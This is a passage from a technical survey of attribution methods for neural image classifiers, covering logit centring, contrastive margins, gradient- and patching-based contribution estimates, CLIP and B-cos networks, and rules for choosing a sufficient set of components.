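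Wang and Wang describe a variant of centring, called mean contrast, which subtracts the average over the other classes only. This multiplies every centred contribution by $n/(n-1)$ and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a network that classifies 200 bird species, they found that heatmaps with mean contrast looked almost the same as the ordinary ones. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reports the same result. We would expect this if training leaves the average weight near zero, because there is then little to subtract. Centring protects against an arbitrary shift, but with many classes it does little to separate one species from a similar one.

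Oh and Noh avoid the shift by training a second head that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. A shift common to all classes would change those decisions, so training fixes the size and sign of each weight. The drawback is that the map describes the second head, while the original head still makes the prediction. Oh and Noh also masked each image with its map and measured the average percentage fall in the network's confidence, where a smaller fall is better. For class activation maps on bird photographs, the second head reduced the fall from 44 to 14 percent with ResNet-50. On car photographs with VGG-16, the fall rose from 31 to 44 percent.

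### Explaining a margin

The other remedy is to explain the lead of one class over another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" For classes A and B, the second question concerns the margin:

$$F_A - F_B = (b_A - b_B) + \sum_j (W_{Aj} - W_{Bj})\,z_j$$

Anything added to both classes' weights cancels in the margin between their logits. In the worked example, the contributions to the margin are −0.4, 2.1, 0.6, −0.9 and 0.5, which total 1.9. Component 1, the largest contributor to A's logit, lowers A's margin over B because it adds even more to B's logit. Component 2 contributes more than the whole margin.

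Which component contributes the most depends on the competing class. Component 1 contributes the most to the margin of A over C, 3.2 out of 4.5, but it does not help distinguish A from B.

Margins are more sensitive to reconstruction error than logits. The two latents from the previous section contribute 1.7 and 0.6 to the margin of A over B, and the residual contributes −0.4. The residual accounted for 1 percent of A's logit, but its contribution to the margin is about a fifth of the margin's size. A dictionary can therefore reproduce each logit well and still miss much of the difference between two similar classes.

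A network with only two classes can use a single score instead of two logits, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. Wang and Wang prove that the weights for this score are equivalent to the difference between the two sets of weights in the softmax version, so contributions to the score are already margin contributions.

### Contrasts in image classifiers

When each class is explained separately, the explanations for two likely classes often look alike. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives the example of a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class score backwards through the network to the pixels, marked both animals for both classes. A contrastive version marked only the zebra for the class "zebra".

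A margin compares only two classes, so Wang and Wang instead subtract a weighted average of all the other classes, giving more weight to likelier ones. For A in the worked example, B gets a weight of 0.93 and C gets 0.07. The contributions are −0.15, 2.0, 0.61, −0.89 and 0.49, close to those for the margin over B. Multiplying them by $p_A(1-p_A)$ gives the gradient of A's probability times the activations, so explaining the probability this way also contrasts A mainly with its most likely alternatives.

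One of their photographs shows a black-footed albatross, but the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 73 percent and albatross only 22 percent. They blurred the regions that counted against "albatross" according to Grad-CAM, an extension of class activation mapping to other architectures. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 5 percent. When they used the weighted contrast to choose the regions instead, the probability rose to about 84 percent.

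The pattern held across bird photographs in which a second class was also plausible. When Wang and Wang kept only the regions that supported the second class, its share of the top two classes' probability rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.78 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues obtained 0.46 and 0.76, although their heatmaps did not look like the published ones. This test compares two classes directly, so it favours a method designed to separate them.

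In one case, Herdt and Otero Baguer contrasted two classes and found features that the single-class explanations had missed. The six image crops explaining "Alaskan malamute" showed much the same noses, eyes and ears as the six explaining "Siberian husky". The researchers then trained a linear classifier on a hidden layer to separate the two breeds and extracted the components on the malamute side. Three of these components showed dog feet on grass, grass alone, and the tops of human heads.

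To test the last of these, they pasted a person into 60 pictures that the network had labelled as huskies. The average probability of "malamute" rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the average probability of "husky" fell from 0.38 to 0.27. A black patch of the same shape lowered both probabilities slightly, so covering part of the picture does not explain the result. The person came from a picture that the network had labelled as a malamute, so other people might have a weaker effect. The directions also came from a separately trained classifier, so they are not margin contributions at the network's own head.

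Comparing a class with the others, as a probability does, is not always an advantage. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used networks with a planted visual trigger, so the correct location of the evidence was known. Explanations of the logit located it better than explanations of the probability, though the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. However, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports worse scores for logits than for probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier it tested. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred the logit because probabilities saturate. If one strong component already brings the probability close to 1, a second can hardly raise it, so the two share a fixed total and each seems to matter less. A margin between class logits avoids this saturation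 while still including the competing class.

### Which question each choice answers

| Question | Comp. 1 | Comp. 2 | Comp. 3 | Comp. 4 | Comp. 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What adds up to A's logit? | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Why is A's logit above its dataset average? | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 2.45 |
| Why does A score above the average class? | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.47 | −0.57 | 0.3 | 2.13 |
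| Why A rather than B? | −0.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Why A rather than C? | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Why is A's lead over B larger than average? | −0.05 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The last row combines both choices, with contributions of $(W_{Aj} - W_{Bj})(z_j - r_j)$. All six rows are correct for the same image and network. The first row also involves a choice, because it compares the image with a feature vector of zeros, which perhaps no real picture produces. It also depends on the part of the weights that softmax cancels. The mean describes no particular picture either, and it changes with the dataset. A reference image gives activations that the network does produce, but someone has to pick the image.

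No baseline is neutral, so an explanation should state its baseline and the competing class, if any. The most informative competing class is usually the runner-up when the prediction is correct. For a wrong prediction, it is the true class, even if several others scored higher, because the person investigating wants to know why the network didn't predict it.

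## How are contributions computed for components in earlier layers?

At the linear head, with a zero baseline, a component's contribution is both its share of the logit and the amount the logit would fall if the component were removed. In earlier layers these two numbers can differ because there are non-linear operations between the component and the logit. A ReLU passes on a change in its input only while the input is positive. Attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the activations themselves, and normalisation divides them all by a common length. The effect of one component therefore depends on the others, so its contribution can't be computed by multiplying its activation by a fixed weight $W_{cj}$.

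Earlier layers are worth explaining because they often hold simpler patterns. In a network built by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, a component for yellow in an early layer contributed 4.3 percent of the logit for "school bus".

### Direct and indirect effects

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and ResNets have similar shortcuts. An earlier component can therefore affect a logit in two ways. Its direct effect comes from the vector it adds to the stream, which remains in the sum up to the output. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, whose outputs change because this vector is part of their input.

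Suppose the network in the worked example has an earlier component that adds 1 to the activation of component 2 through a direct path. A later layer also responds to this earlier component and adds 1 to the activation of component 4.

| Effect of the earlier component | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through component 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indirect, through component 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **0.3** | **0.5** |

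The direct path alone suggests that the component is evidence for A over B, but its total effect favours B, and removing it would raise A's lead from 1.9 to 2.1.

To separate the routes in a real network, researchers change the component while holding some later quantity at its original value. Any effect that remains must have come through another route. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this to attention by freezing the attention weights. Swapping a whole activation vector for one from another input still had 90 percent of its usual effect, so most of that effect did not depend on changes in those weights.

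The residual stream also limits what a single layer can explain. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) removed either the attention output of one Vision Transformer block or all the hidden neurons in its MLP. Performance fell by only about 10 percent, because the stream still carried information from earlier blocks. Later layers may also partly compensate for the removed components.

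### Gradient times activation

The simplest general method replaces the fixed weight with the gradient and scores component $j$ as

$$z_j\,\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial z_j}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give this score for every component in every layer. The gradient covers both the direct and the indirect routes. But it is the slope at the current activations, so the score equals the effect of removing a component only if the slope stays constant as that component's activation goes to zero.

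Gradient-based scores can be 0 for the only components that produce a logit, as in this example based on one from Shrikumar and colleagues. Suppose a logit is $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ and both components have activation 1. Their sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change in either has no effect, and both gradients and both scores are 0. Removing either component alone also changes nothing, because the other still reaches the cap, but removing both lowers the logit from 1 to 0. The scores therefore match the effect of each single removal but not the effect of removing both.

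If $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is 0, the scores also give the wrong effect for removing a single component. The gradient with respect to $z_1$ is still 0, but removing $z_1$ lowers the logit from 1 to 0. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses this case, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, to show that a gradient can miss a variable the output depends on.

Gradient times activation can also overstate a contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input before cutting off negative values. At an input of 10.1 the output is 0.1, so removing the input would lower the output by only 0.1, but gradient times activation gives the input a score of 10.1.

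### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which use the average slope along the straight path from the baseline. The score is

$$(z_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial z_j}\big(r + \alpha(z - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $F_c(z) - F_c(r)$, a property called completeness.

In the example with both activations at 1 and a baseline of zero, both components have the value $\alpha$ at fraction $\alpha$ of the path. Their sum is below the cap for the first half of the path, where each gradient is 1, and above it for the second half, where each gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so each component scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole logit. However, removing either component alone doesn't change the logit, so the scores don't measure the effect of removing one component.

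For a hidden layer, the path must also be chosen, and Melander and colleagues describe two versions. The first moves the hidden activations in a straight line, possibly through combinations that no image produces. The second moves the input image in a straight line from the baseline image and uses the hidden activations that result, which also allows each contribution to be divided among the pixels. Both versions are complete, but they can give different scores. Suppose that, in the second version, $z_1$ rises to 1 before $z_2$ starts to rise. Then $z_1$ scores 1 and $z_2$ scores 0, although both end at the same value and have the same role in the formula.

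Each step along the path needs its own forward and backward pass. On ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues measured 293 milliseconds per image with ten steps and 93 milliseconds for a variant of gradient times activation. On Gemma-3n, a language model with over 5 billion parameters, the two methods took about 8 seconds and 0.72 seconds, respectively.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, a faster alternative that needs only one backward pass. At each non-linear unit, it replaces the slope with the unit's change in output from the baseline divided by its change in input. In the saturated example, this also gives 0.5 and 0.5. But when a logit equals the smaller of two inputs, the basic rule assigns the whole contribution to the smaller input, even though the logit depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule for such cases, which treats positive and negative changes separately.

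### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect on the output directly, without using gradients. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the component's activation with zero or its value on another input, recomputes the later layers and records the change in the output. This gives the exact effect of that replacement, including indirect effects through later layers, but requires a separate run for each component.

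Attribution patching estimates all these results at once. If $z_j'$ is the replacement value, the estimated change is

$$(z_j' - z_j)\,\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial z_j}$$

According to *AtP* (2024), scoring every component for a given pair of inputs takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If the replacement activation is zero, the second input is unnecessary and the estimated fall in the logit is the gradient times the activation.

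| Method | Scores at $z = (1, 1)$ | Scores at $z = (2, 0)$ | Cost for $N$ components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one component at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | $N + 1$ forward passes |
| Gradient times activation, or attribution patching to zero | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | about $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes |

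The estimate can be poor in language models, where it has mostly been tested. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated with measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. For the connection with the most extreme score, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its replacement, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated the total effect.

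*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the error to this bending. To leading order, the error is half the curvature of the output along the direction of the replacement, times the squared size of the change. The paper corrects the estimate by adding this second-order term, assuming that the output is a smooth function of the activations. The correction would not fix the estimate for $z = (2, 0)$, where the slope and the curvature are both zero at the current activation.

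Gradients can also miss effects that pass through attention. When softmax gives a position a very small attention weight $\alpha$, a small change in the underlying score barely changes the weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* estimates that the score must rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 when $\alpha = 0.01$, before the weight becomes large. A large replacement could raise the score that much, but the gradient would barely reflect the effect.

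The fast estimate's errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error in GPT-2. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors on another. It may therefore be enough to use the fast estimate for most components and measure a few exactly.

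### Contributions to CLIP's image-text score

CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vector of each class name. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so their lengths don't affect it.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) adapted attribution patching to this score in *From What to How*. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents, at most 64 active at once, on the classification token after the last transformer block. Only a normalisation, a projection and the cosine lie between that token and the score, but the normalisation and the cosine are nonlinear. A latent's contribution is the fall in the score when its activation is set to zero, which they estimate as gradient times activation.

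They compared this estimate with the logit lens, which reads a component directly through the output weights. For CLIP, the logit lens passes a latent's direction through the last steps by itself, as if nothing else were active, and takes the cosine with the text vector. The result is the same for every image. Dreyer and colleagues derive how the two are related when the constants in the normalisation are negligible:

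$$R_j \approx s_j\,\big(\ell_j - y\cos(v_j, x)\big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the logit lens value, $y$ is the image's score for the text, $x$ is the image vector, and $v_j$ is the latent's vector after the last steps. The factor $s_j$ grows with the latent's activation. The subtracted term is large when the score is already high and the latent points in nearly the same direction as the image vector.

Ignoring the normalisation, suppose an image vector consists of 3 units of a bird latent and 4 units of a sky latent, at right angles. The text "gull" has a cosine of 0.3 with the bird direction and 0.1 with the sky direction, so the image scores 0.26. Both logit lens values are positive, but removing the sky latent would raise the score to 0.3, because the sky latent turns the image vector away from the text. Gradient times activation gives about 0.086 for the bird and −0.086 for the sky. The signs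 are right, but the sizes differ from the exact effects: removing the bird latent lowers the score by 0.16, and removing the sky latent raises it by 0.04.

The two estimates cancel because multiplying the whole activation vector by a constant leaves the score unchanged. The estimates for all latents, the SAE's offset and the residual must therefore add up to zero. They can be used to rank the latents, but not as percentages of the score, because they don't add up to it.

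To test the rankings, Dreyer and colleagues used 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero one after another and recorded how far the score fell. They also started with all latents at zero and restored them in ranked order. In the large CLIP model used for the main test, gradient times activation gave the steepest fall and the fastest recovery. Across the other models, activation times logit lens did about as well for removing latents but often worse for restoring them, perhaps because the subtracted term matters more when few latents are active. Integrated gradients were generally better once many latents had been removed. In the two largest models, the most active latent sometimes contributed nothing or even lowered the score, like the sky in the example.

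The advantage over the logit lens disappeared when Dreyer and colleagues averaged each latent's score over 500 random images instead of images of the class. Every method that depends on these images did much worse, and the logit lens performed best. Latents specific to one class have average scores close to zero over random images, as they do over a whole dataset.

They then looked for latents whose contribution to a class score was at least about three standard deviations above what was usual in training images of that class. They inspected these by hand and counted over 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, or compound names such as "Egyptian cat". Others came from writing in the picture or misleading backgrounds.

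A separate study of skin cancer trained a linear classifier on the image vectors of a medical CLIP model. Two latents for red or pink backgrounds contributed an average of 4.9 and 2.8 percent of the output for "not melanoma". Adding red to the pictures cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, which supports the explanation that the classifier treats red as evidence against melanoma. Training with random changes along the red direction reduced this loss from 20.6 to 5.1 points.

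### Building a network whose contributions add up

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid the approximation by changing the network. FaCT, their model, uses B-cos layers, in which a unit with weight vector $w$ of length 1 and input $x$ computes

$$(w\cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|^{B-1}$$

The exponent $B$ is a fixed setting. The second factor shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For a given input this factor is a number, so we can multiply it into the weights. The layer then acts as a matrix $\tilde W(x)$, which depends on the input, applied to $x$. A stack of such layers is a product of these matrices, so it is also a single matrix that depends on the input.

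This works only if the layers add no constants. At $z = (1, 1)$, the saturated logit $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z_1 - z_2)$ is also a linear function with input-dependent weights, but both weights are 0 and the constant supplies the entire logit. B-cos layers have no constants, so the weighted inputs account for the entire logit.

FaCT also needs an SAE without constants, placed at the layer to be explained. The SAE replaces the layer's activations $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h = \sum_k f_k d_k$, and the rest of the network continues from $\hat h$. If $\tilde w_c(\hat h)$ is the row of the combined matrix for class $c$, then

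$$F_c = \tilde w_c(\hat h)\cdot\hat h = \sum_k f_k\,\big(\tilde w_c(\hat h)\cdot d_k\big)$$

This formula has the same form as the decomposition at the linear head, except that the weights depend on the image. In a layer with many positions, it also sums over them. The contributions at any layer add up exactly to the logit. Because the earlier layers are also B-cos layers, a latent's activation can be divided in the same way among the pixels or among latents of an earlier layer. For instance, an early latent for curves supplied 2.9 percent of the activation of a later latent for wheels.

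Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Take a B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and inputs 3 and 4. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, all of it assigned to the first input. But removing the second input raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input's effect is −1.2. Ordinary gradient times activation gives the two inputs about 2.95 and −1.15, which is much closer to that effect. These contributions also add up to 1.8, so an exact sum does not identify a single correct set. In deletion tests on whole networks, though, FaCT's contributions ranked latents better than the older importance measures that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried, one of which needed more than 32,000 forward passes per image.

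On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3 points of accuracy against the same B-cos network without an SAE, in two convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer. For one of the convolutional networks, adding the SAE raised the time to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to between 108 and 112. Earlier layers needed more active latents per image to reach the same accuracy. At some early layers, a few latents were active in every image and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent the average activation, which an SAE with constants could store in its offset.

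FaCT has no residual term because the network never receives the residual. The contributions explain the logit of the rebuilt network, which can make different predictions from the original. The original must also be a B-cos network, so the method cannot explain an ordinary ResNet-50 that is already in use.

### Decomposing the contributions themselves

The methods so far find components in the activations and then measure their contributions. CODEC, a method by Melander and colleagues, computes contributions first and then finds components in them. It uses integrated gradients with ten steps to compute every hidden neuron's contribution to the highest logit, then adds up the contributions over the positions in each channel. An SAE is then trained to express these lists of contributions as sums of a few recurring patterns, called modes. The channels in a mode tend to raise the predicted class's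 logit together, whereas the channels in an ordinary SAE latent tend to be active together.

The CODEC experiments used ResNet-50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The SAE explained 85 percent of the variance in contributions, and a similar SAE explained 84 percent of the variance in activations. The modes include only positive contributions, so they omit evidence against the predicted class, such as that from component 4 in the worked example.

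Sparsity was measured with an index that is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is non-zero. In every layer of ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations, and they became sparser with depth. The result was similar for contributions to the margin between the two highest logits. At a given layer, a short list of channels should therefore cover more of the total contribution than of the total activation, and the list can be shorter in later layers.

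Early channels also tended to add to the logit at some positions and subtract similar amounts at others, so their net contribution can be small even when their effects at individual positions are large. This tendency weakened with depth.

In a Vision Transformer, too, contributions were sparser than activations, but sparsity changed differently with depth. Melander and colleagues say that it fell over the first layers and rose towards the last, although they call this an "inverted U", which would mean the opposite. In the blocks' hidden neurons, sparsity came close to its maximum near the end and then dropped in the final layer.

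The modes also identified channels that particular classes depended on. For the spider class "black widow", removing the 2 percent of ResNet-50 channels that ranked highest in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class but hardly affected others. Achieving a comparable effect with modes learned from activations required removing more channels. In the deeper half of the Vision Transformer, removing the channels selected by activation modes hurt other classes more than the intended one.

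## Where should the cut-off between kept and dropped components lie?

Sorting the components by contribution ranks them but does not determine where the cut-off should lie. In the worked example, the contributions to A in descending order are 4.0 (component 1), 2.4 (component 2), 1.0 (component 3), 0.6 (component 5) and −0.5 (component 4). The table adds the components in this order and gives the logits from the kept components alone.

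| Components kept | A | B | C | Share of A's positive contributions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 50% | B |
| 1, 2 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 80% | A |
| 1, 2, 3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 92.5% | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 100% | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 100% | A |

### Fixed numbers, values and shares

The simplest selection rule keeps a fixed number of components, $K$, so readers know in advance how long the list will be. However, it keeps the same number whether one component supplies nearly all of an image's class logit or fifty contribute equally. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) select input features such as words and groups of pixels. They blame a preset $K$ for the inconsistent results that many selection methods give in different settings.

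A fixed cut-off keeps every component that contributes at least a set amount to the logit. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps components 1, 2 and 3 for A, only component 1 for B, and components 1 and 2 for C. However, the scale of the logits differs between networks. If we doubled all the weights in the head, every prediction would stay the same, but component 5's contribution to A would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 and pass the cut-off.

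Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation*, multiply activations by class weights, remove the units by rescaling the products so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and apply a threshold that the user sets. In the worked example, the rescaled contributions of components 1 to 5 are 1, 0.64, 0.33, 0 and 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps components 1 and 2. But each rescaled value depends on the smallest and largest contributions. If component 1 contributed 8.0 instead of 4.0, component 2 would fall to 0.34 and be dropped, although its own contribution had not changed. Stergiou and colleagues also adjusted the threshold to the complexity of the network so that the method would find enough features, which brings back part of the choice of $K$.

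Researchers can also add components until together they supply a set share of the total positive contribution. A target of 80 percent keeps components 1 and 2, 85 percent adds component 3, and 95 percent adds component 5. This rule keeps few components for images where a few dominate and many where the contributions are spread out. The selection also depends on the denominator. Components 1 and 2 supply 80 percent of the positive contributions but 85.3 percent of the logit, so a target of 85 percent of the logit stops one component earlier. The absolute contributions add up to 8.5, and a target of 95 percent of that total keeps all five components.

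None of these rules comes with a reason for where its cut-off is set. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, first took the 500 latents with the largest positive coefficients in a linear classifier, then kept those whose accuracy score for a biological concept exceeded a simple baseline by 0.2. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and expect latents just below it to be meaningfully related to the concept too.

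### Small terms that cancel a large one

Vo and colleagues also object that applying a threshold to each feature separately does not guarantee that the kept features will work as a set. The dropped features may each contribute little but together determine the class.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) extracted several patterns for each digit from a network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. They multiplied each pattern's activation by its weight to measure its effect. In one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, a pattern for 9 had the largest positive effect, but many small negative terms lowered the score for 9, and 3 scored slightly higher.

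The same thing can happen at a linear head. Suppose one component contributes 3 to the logit of "3" and 6 to the logit of "9". Forty others contribute nothing to "3" and −0.08 each to "9". The logits are 3.0 and 2.8, so the network predicts "3". A cut-off of 0.1 on the absolute contribution keeps only the first component, which changes the prediction to "9". Keeping the five largest contributions, or 95 percent of the positive contribution, gives the same wrong answer. If contributions are measured to the margin of "3" over "9" instead, the forty terms become positive, but at 0.08 each they are still below the cut-off.

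Readers can see this problem if a short explanation includes the total of the dropped terms for each class. Here the total would be 0 for "3" and −3.2 for "9", which shows that the unlisted components determined the outcome. In the worked example, where components 1 and 2 are kept, the dropped terms add 1.1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.7 to C, so they hardly affect the comparison.

### Stopping when the prediction returns

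VisionLogic, the method by Geng and colleagues, uses the prediction itself to decide where to stop. It sorts the components by their contribution to the predicted class $c$. Starting from the constants $b_k$ of all the classes, it adds the components in this order, updating every class logit at each step. After $m$ components the logit of class $k$ is

$$F_k^{(m)} = b_k + \sum_{r=1}^{m} W_{k\pi_r}\, z_{\pi_r}$$

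where $\pi_r$ is the component in position $r$. The procedure stops at the first $m$, from 1 upwards, for which class $c$ has the highest logit. The components added so far are the prediction-preserving prefix.

In the worked example, component 1 alone gives 4.0 for A and 4.4 for B, so the procedure continues. Component 2 raises A to 6.4 and B to only 4.7, so the procedure stops, with components 1 and 2 as the prefix.

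This rule needs no numerical setting, and the head still predicts $c$ when we set all activations outside the prefix to zero. For the house number above, the procedure must add 38 of the forty small terms before "3" has the highest logit, so the prefix has 39 components. Cancellation therefore lengthens the explanation but does not make it misleading. The rule also takes little computation. Sorting $d$ features takes about $d \log d$ steps, and the additions take at most one step for each pair of class and feature, or about two million for ResNet-50.

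Geng and colleagues stop adding components as soon as the class is ahead by any margin. The kept components may therefore give the class only a small lead, even if the full network predicts it with high confidence.

The prefix also depends on the part of the weights that softmax cancels. With the shifted weights from the earlier example, component 2 comes first and is enough to give A, so it is the whole prefix. Centring the weights gives the same prefix. Such changes affect the order in which the procedure tries the components, but not whether a given set preserves the prediction.

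### How many components the prefix contains

Geng and colleagues applied the procedure to four ImageNet networks: ViT-B/16 (the Base Vision Transformer), ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base, and Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. For each class, they used the training images the network classified correctly, about 1.2 million in all. The figures in the table are medians, except for the number of features.

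| Network | Features at the head | Active per image | Selected per image | Ever selected for a class | Needed for 80% of the class's selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 7 | 3 | 95 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 9 | 4 | 81 | 11 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 15 | 7 | 133 | 23 |

The medians for active and selected features were the same on the 50,000 validation images. These lists are short, but the ResNet-50 result is weaker than its median of 1 suggests. When we keep a single feature $j$, the logit of class $k$ is $b_k + W_{kj} z_j$. Apart from the constants $b_k$, the class with the largest weight for that feature wins, however active the feature is. A median of 1 therefore means that for at least half the images, the feature that contributes most to the predicted class has a larger weight for that class than for any other. That feature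 may still supply only a small part of the logit. In the worked example, component 5 alone also gives A, although it contributes only 0.6 of the 7.5.

Some features appear in the prefixes of many classes. One ConvNeXt feature was selected in at least 1 percent of the images in each of 534 classes, and one Swin feature in 327. A feature that supports hundreds of classes can hardly explain by itself why the network predicted one of them. It may rank high for the same reason as component 1, which contributes a lot to A but even more to B.

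### A second threshold, for activity

The "active" column in the table depends on a separate threshold, which VisionLogic sets only after selecting the components. A feature counts as active if its activation is at least as strong as the weakest one selected for the class in the training images. VisionLogic uses one threshold for positive activations and another for negative ones.

The selection cut-off applies to contributions and varies by image, while the activation threshold is set for each feature in each class and stays the same across images. In a new image, the prefix may therefore include a feature whose activation is below its threshold or leave out one whose activation is above it. The "active" counts also exclude features that were never selected for the class. A median of 2 for ResNet-50 therefore does not mean that only two of its 2,048 features are above zero.

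Geng and colleagues tested the thresholds on the validation images. Depending on the network, 98.6 to 99.5 percent of the selected features already had a threshold for the same class and sign, so the prefixes of new images seldom contain features new to the class. Of the features with a threshold, 97.4 to 98.9 percent reached it, largely because of the way the threshold is set. If a feature was selected in $n$ training images and the new image is of the same kind, the chance that the feature's activation in the new image is lower than all $n$ earlier ones is only about $1/(n+1)$, or 2 percent for $n = 50$. A single unusual training image can also lower the threshold for the whole class.

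### The smallest sufficient set

A set of components is sufficient if it yields the original prediction when all others are ablated, here by setting them to zero. The prefix is always sufficient, but a smaller set may be too. In the worked example, component 2 alone gives 2.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.5 for C, so it is sufficient without component 1. Components 3 and 5 are also each sufficient on their own, so the smallest sufficient set is not unique. Sufficiency is a weak property when all the other components are set to zero.

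With only two classes, there is a simple way to find a smallest set, which is to sort by contribution to the margin. Let $m_j = (W_{Aj} - W_{Bj})\,z_j$ and $b = b_A - b_B$. A set $S$ gives A if

$$b + \sum_{j \in S} m_j > 0$$

The $m$ components with the largest values of $m_j$ have the largest sum of any set of $m$ components. So if any set of $m$ components is sufficient, the first $m$ in the sorted order are too, and no sufficient set is smaller than the first prefix that gives A. In the worked example without class C, the margin contributions in descending order are 2.1, 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.9, and the procedure stops after the first, which belongs to component 2. Sorting by contribution to A's logit would still return components 1 and 2.

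The proof fails with three or more classes because the components must beat every rival at once, and each rival gives a different order. Sorting by the margin over C in the worked example puts component 1 first and again returns components 1 and 2. Sorting by the margin over the runner-up happens to work in this case, but not in general. Suppose that A, B and C have no constants and that three components make these contributions to A's margins:

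| Component | Margin over B | Margin over C |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | −2 |
| Y | −2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** |

Z alone gives A. Sorting by the margin over B gives the order X, Z, Y. C has a higher logit than A with X alone and with X and Z together, so the procedure keeps all three components. Sorting by the margin over C also keeps all three.

No fast method can find the smallest sufficient set of components in every case unless P = NP. Suppose that the constants put class A slightly behind every rival, and that each component lifts A above some rivals and leaves its gap to the others unchanged. The smallest sufficient set is then the smallest group of components that together lift A above every rival. Finding it is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

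For the short prefixes in VisionLogic, we can often search directly for a smaller set. A prefix of one component can't be made smaller. For a prefix of three in ViT-B/16, we would need to test only the 768 single features and 294,528 pairs.

### When the other components can take any value

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) use a stricter definition of sufficiency in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. A set of features explains a prediction if their values guarantee it whatever values the other features take within their allowed ranges. They prove that sorting finds a smallest such set for a two-class linear classifier in time proportional to $d \log d$. The earlier exact algorithms for naive Bayes classifiers, which become linear after taking logarithms, could need exponential time.

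For each feature, the method computes how much the score would drop if the feature took its worst possible value instead of its actual one. It then fixes features at their actual values, starting with the largest drop, until the prediction would hold even with all the others at their worst. This is a knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but here every feature has the same knapsack weight, so taking the largest first is optimal, by the argument used above for the margin with these drops in place of $m_j$.

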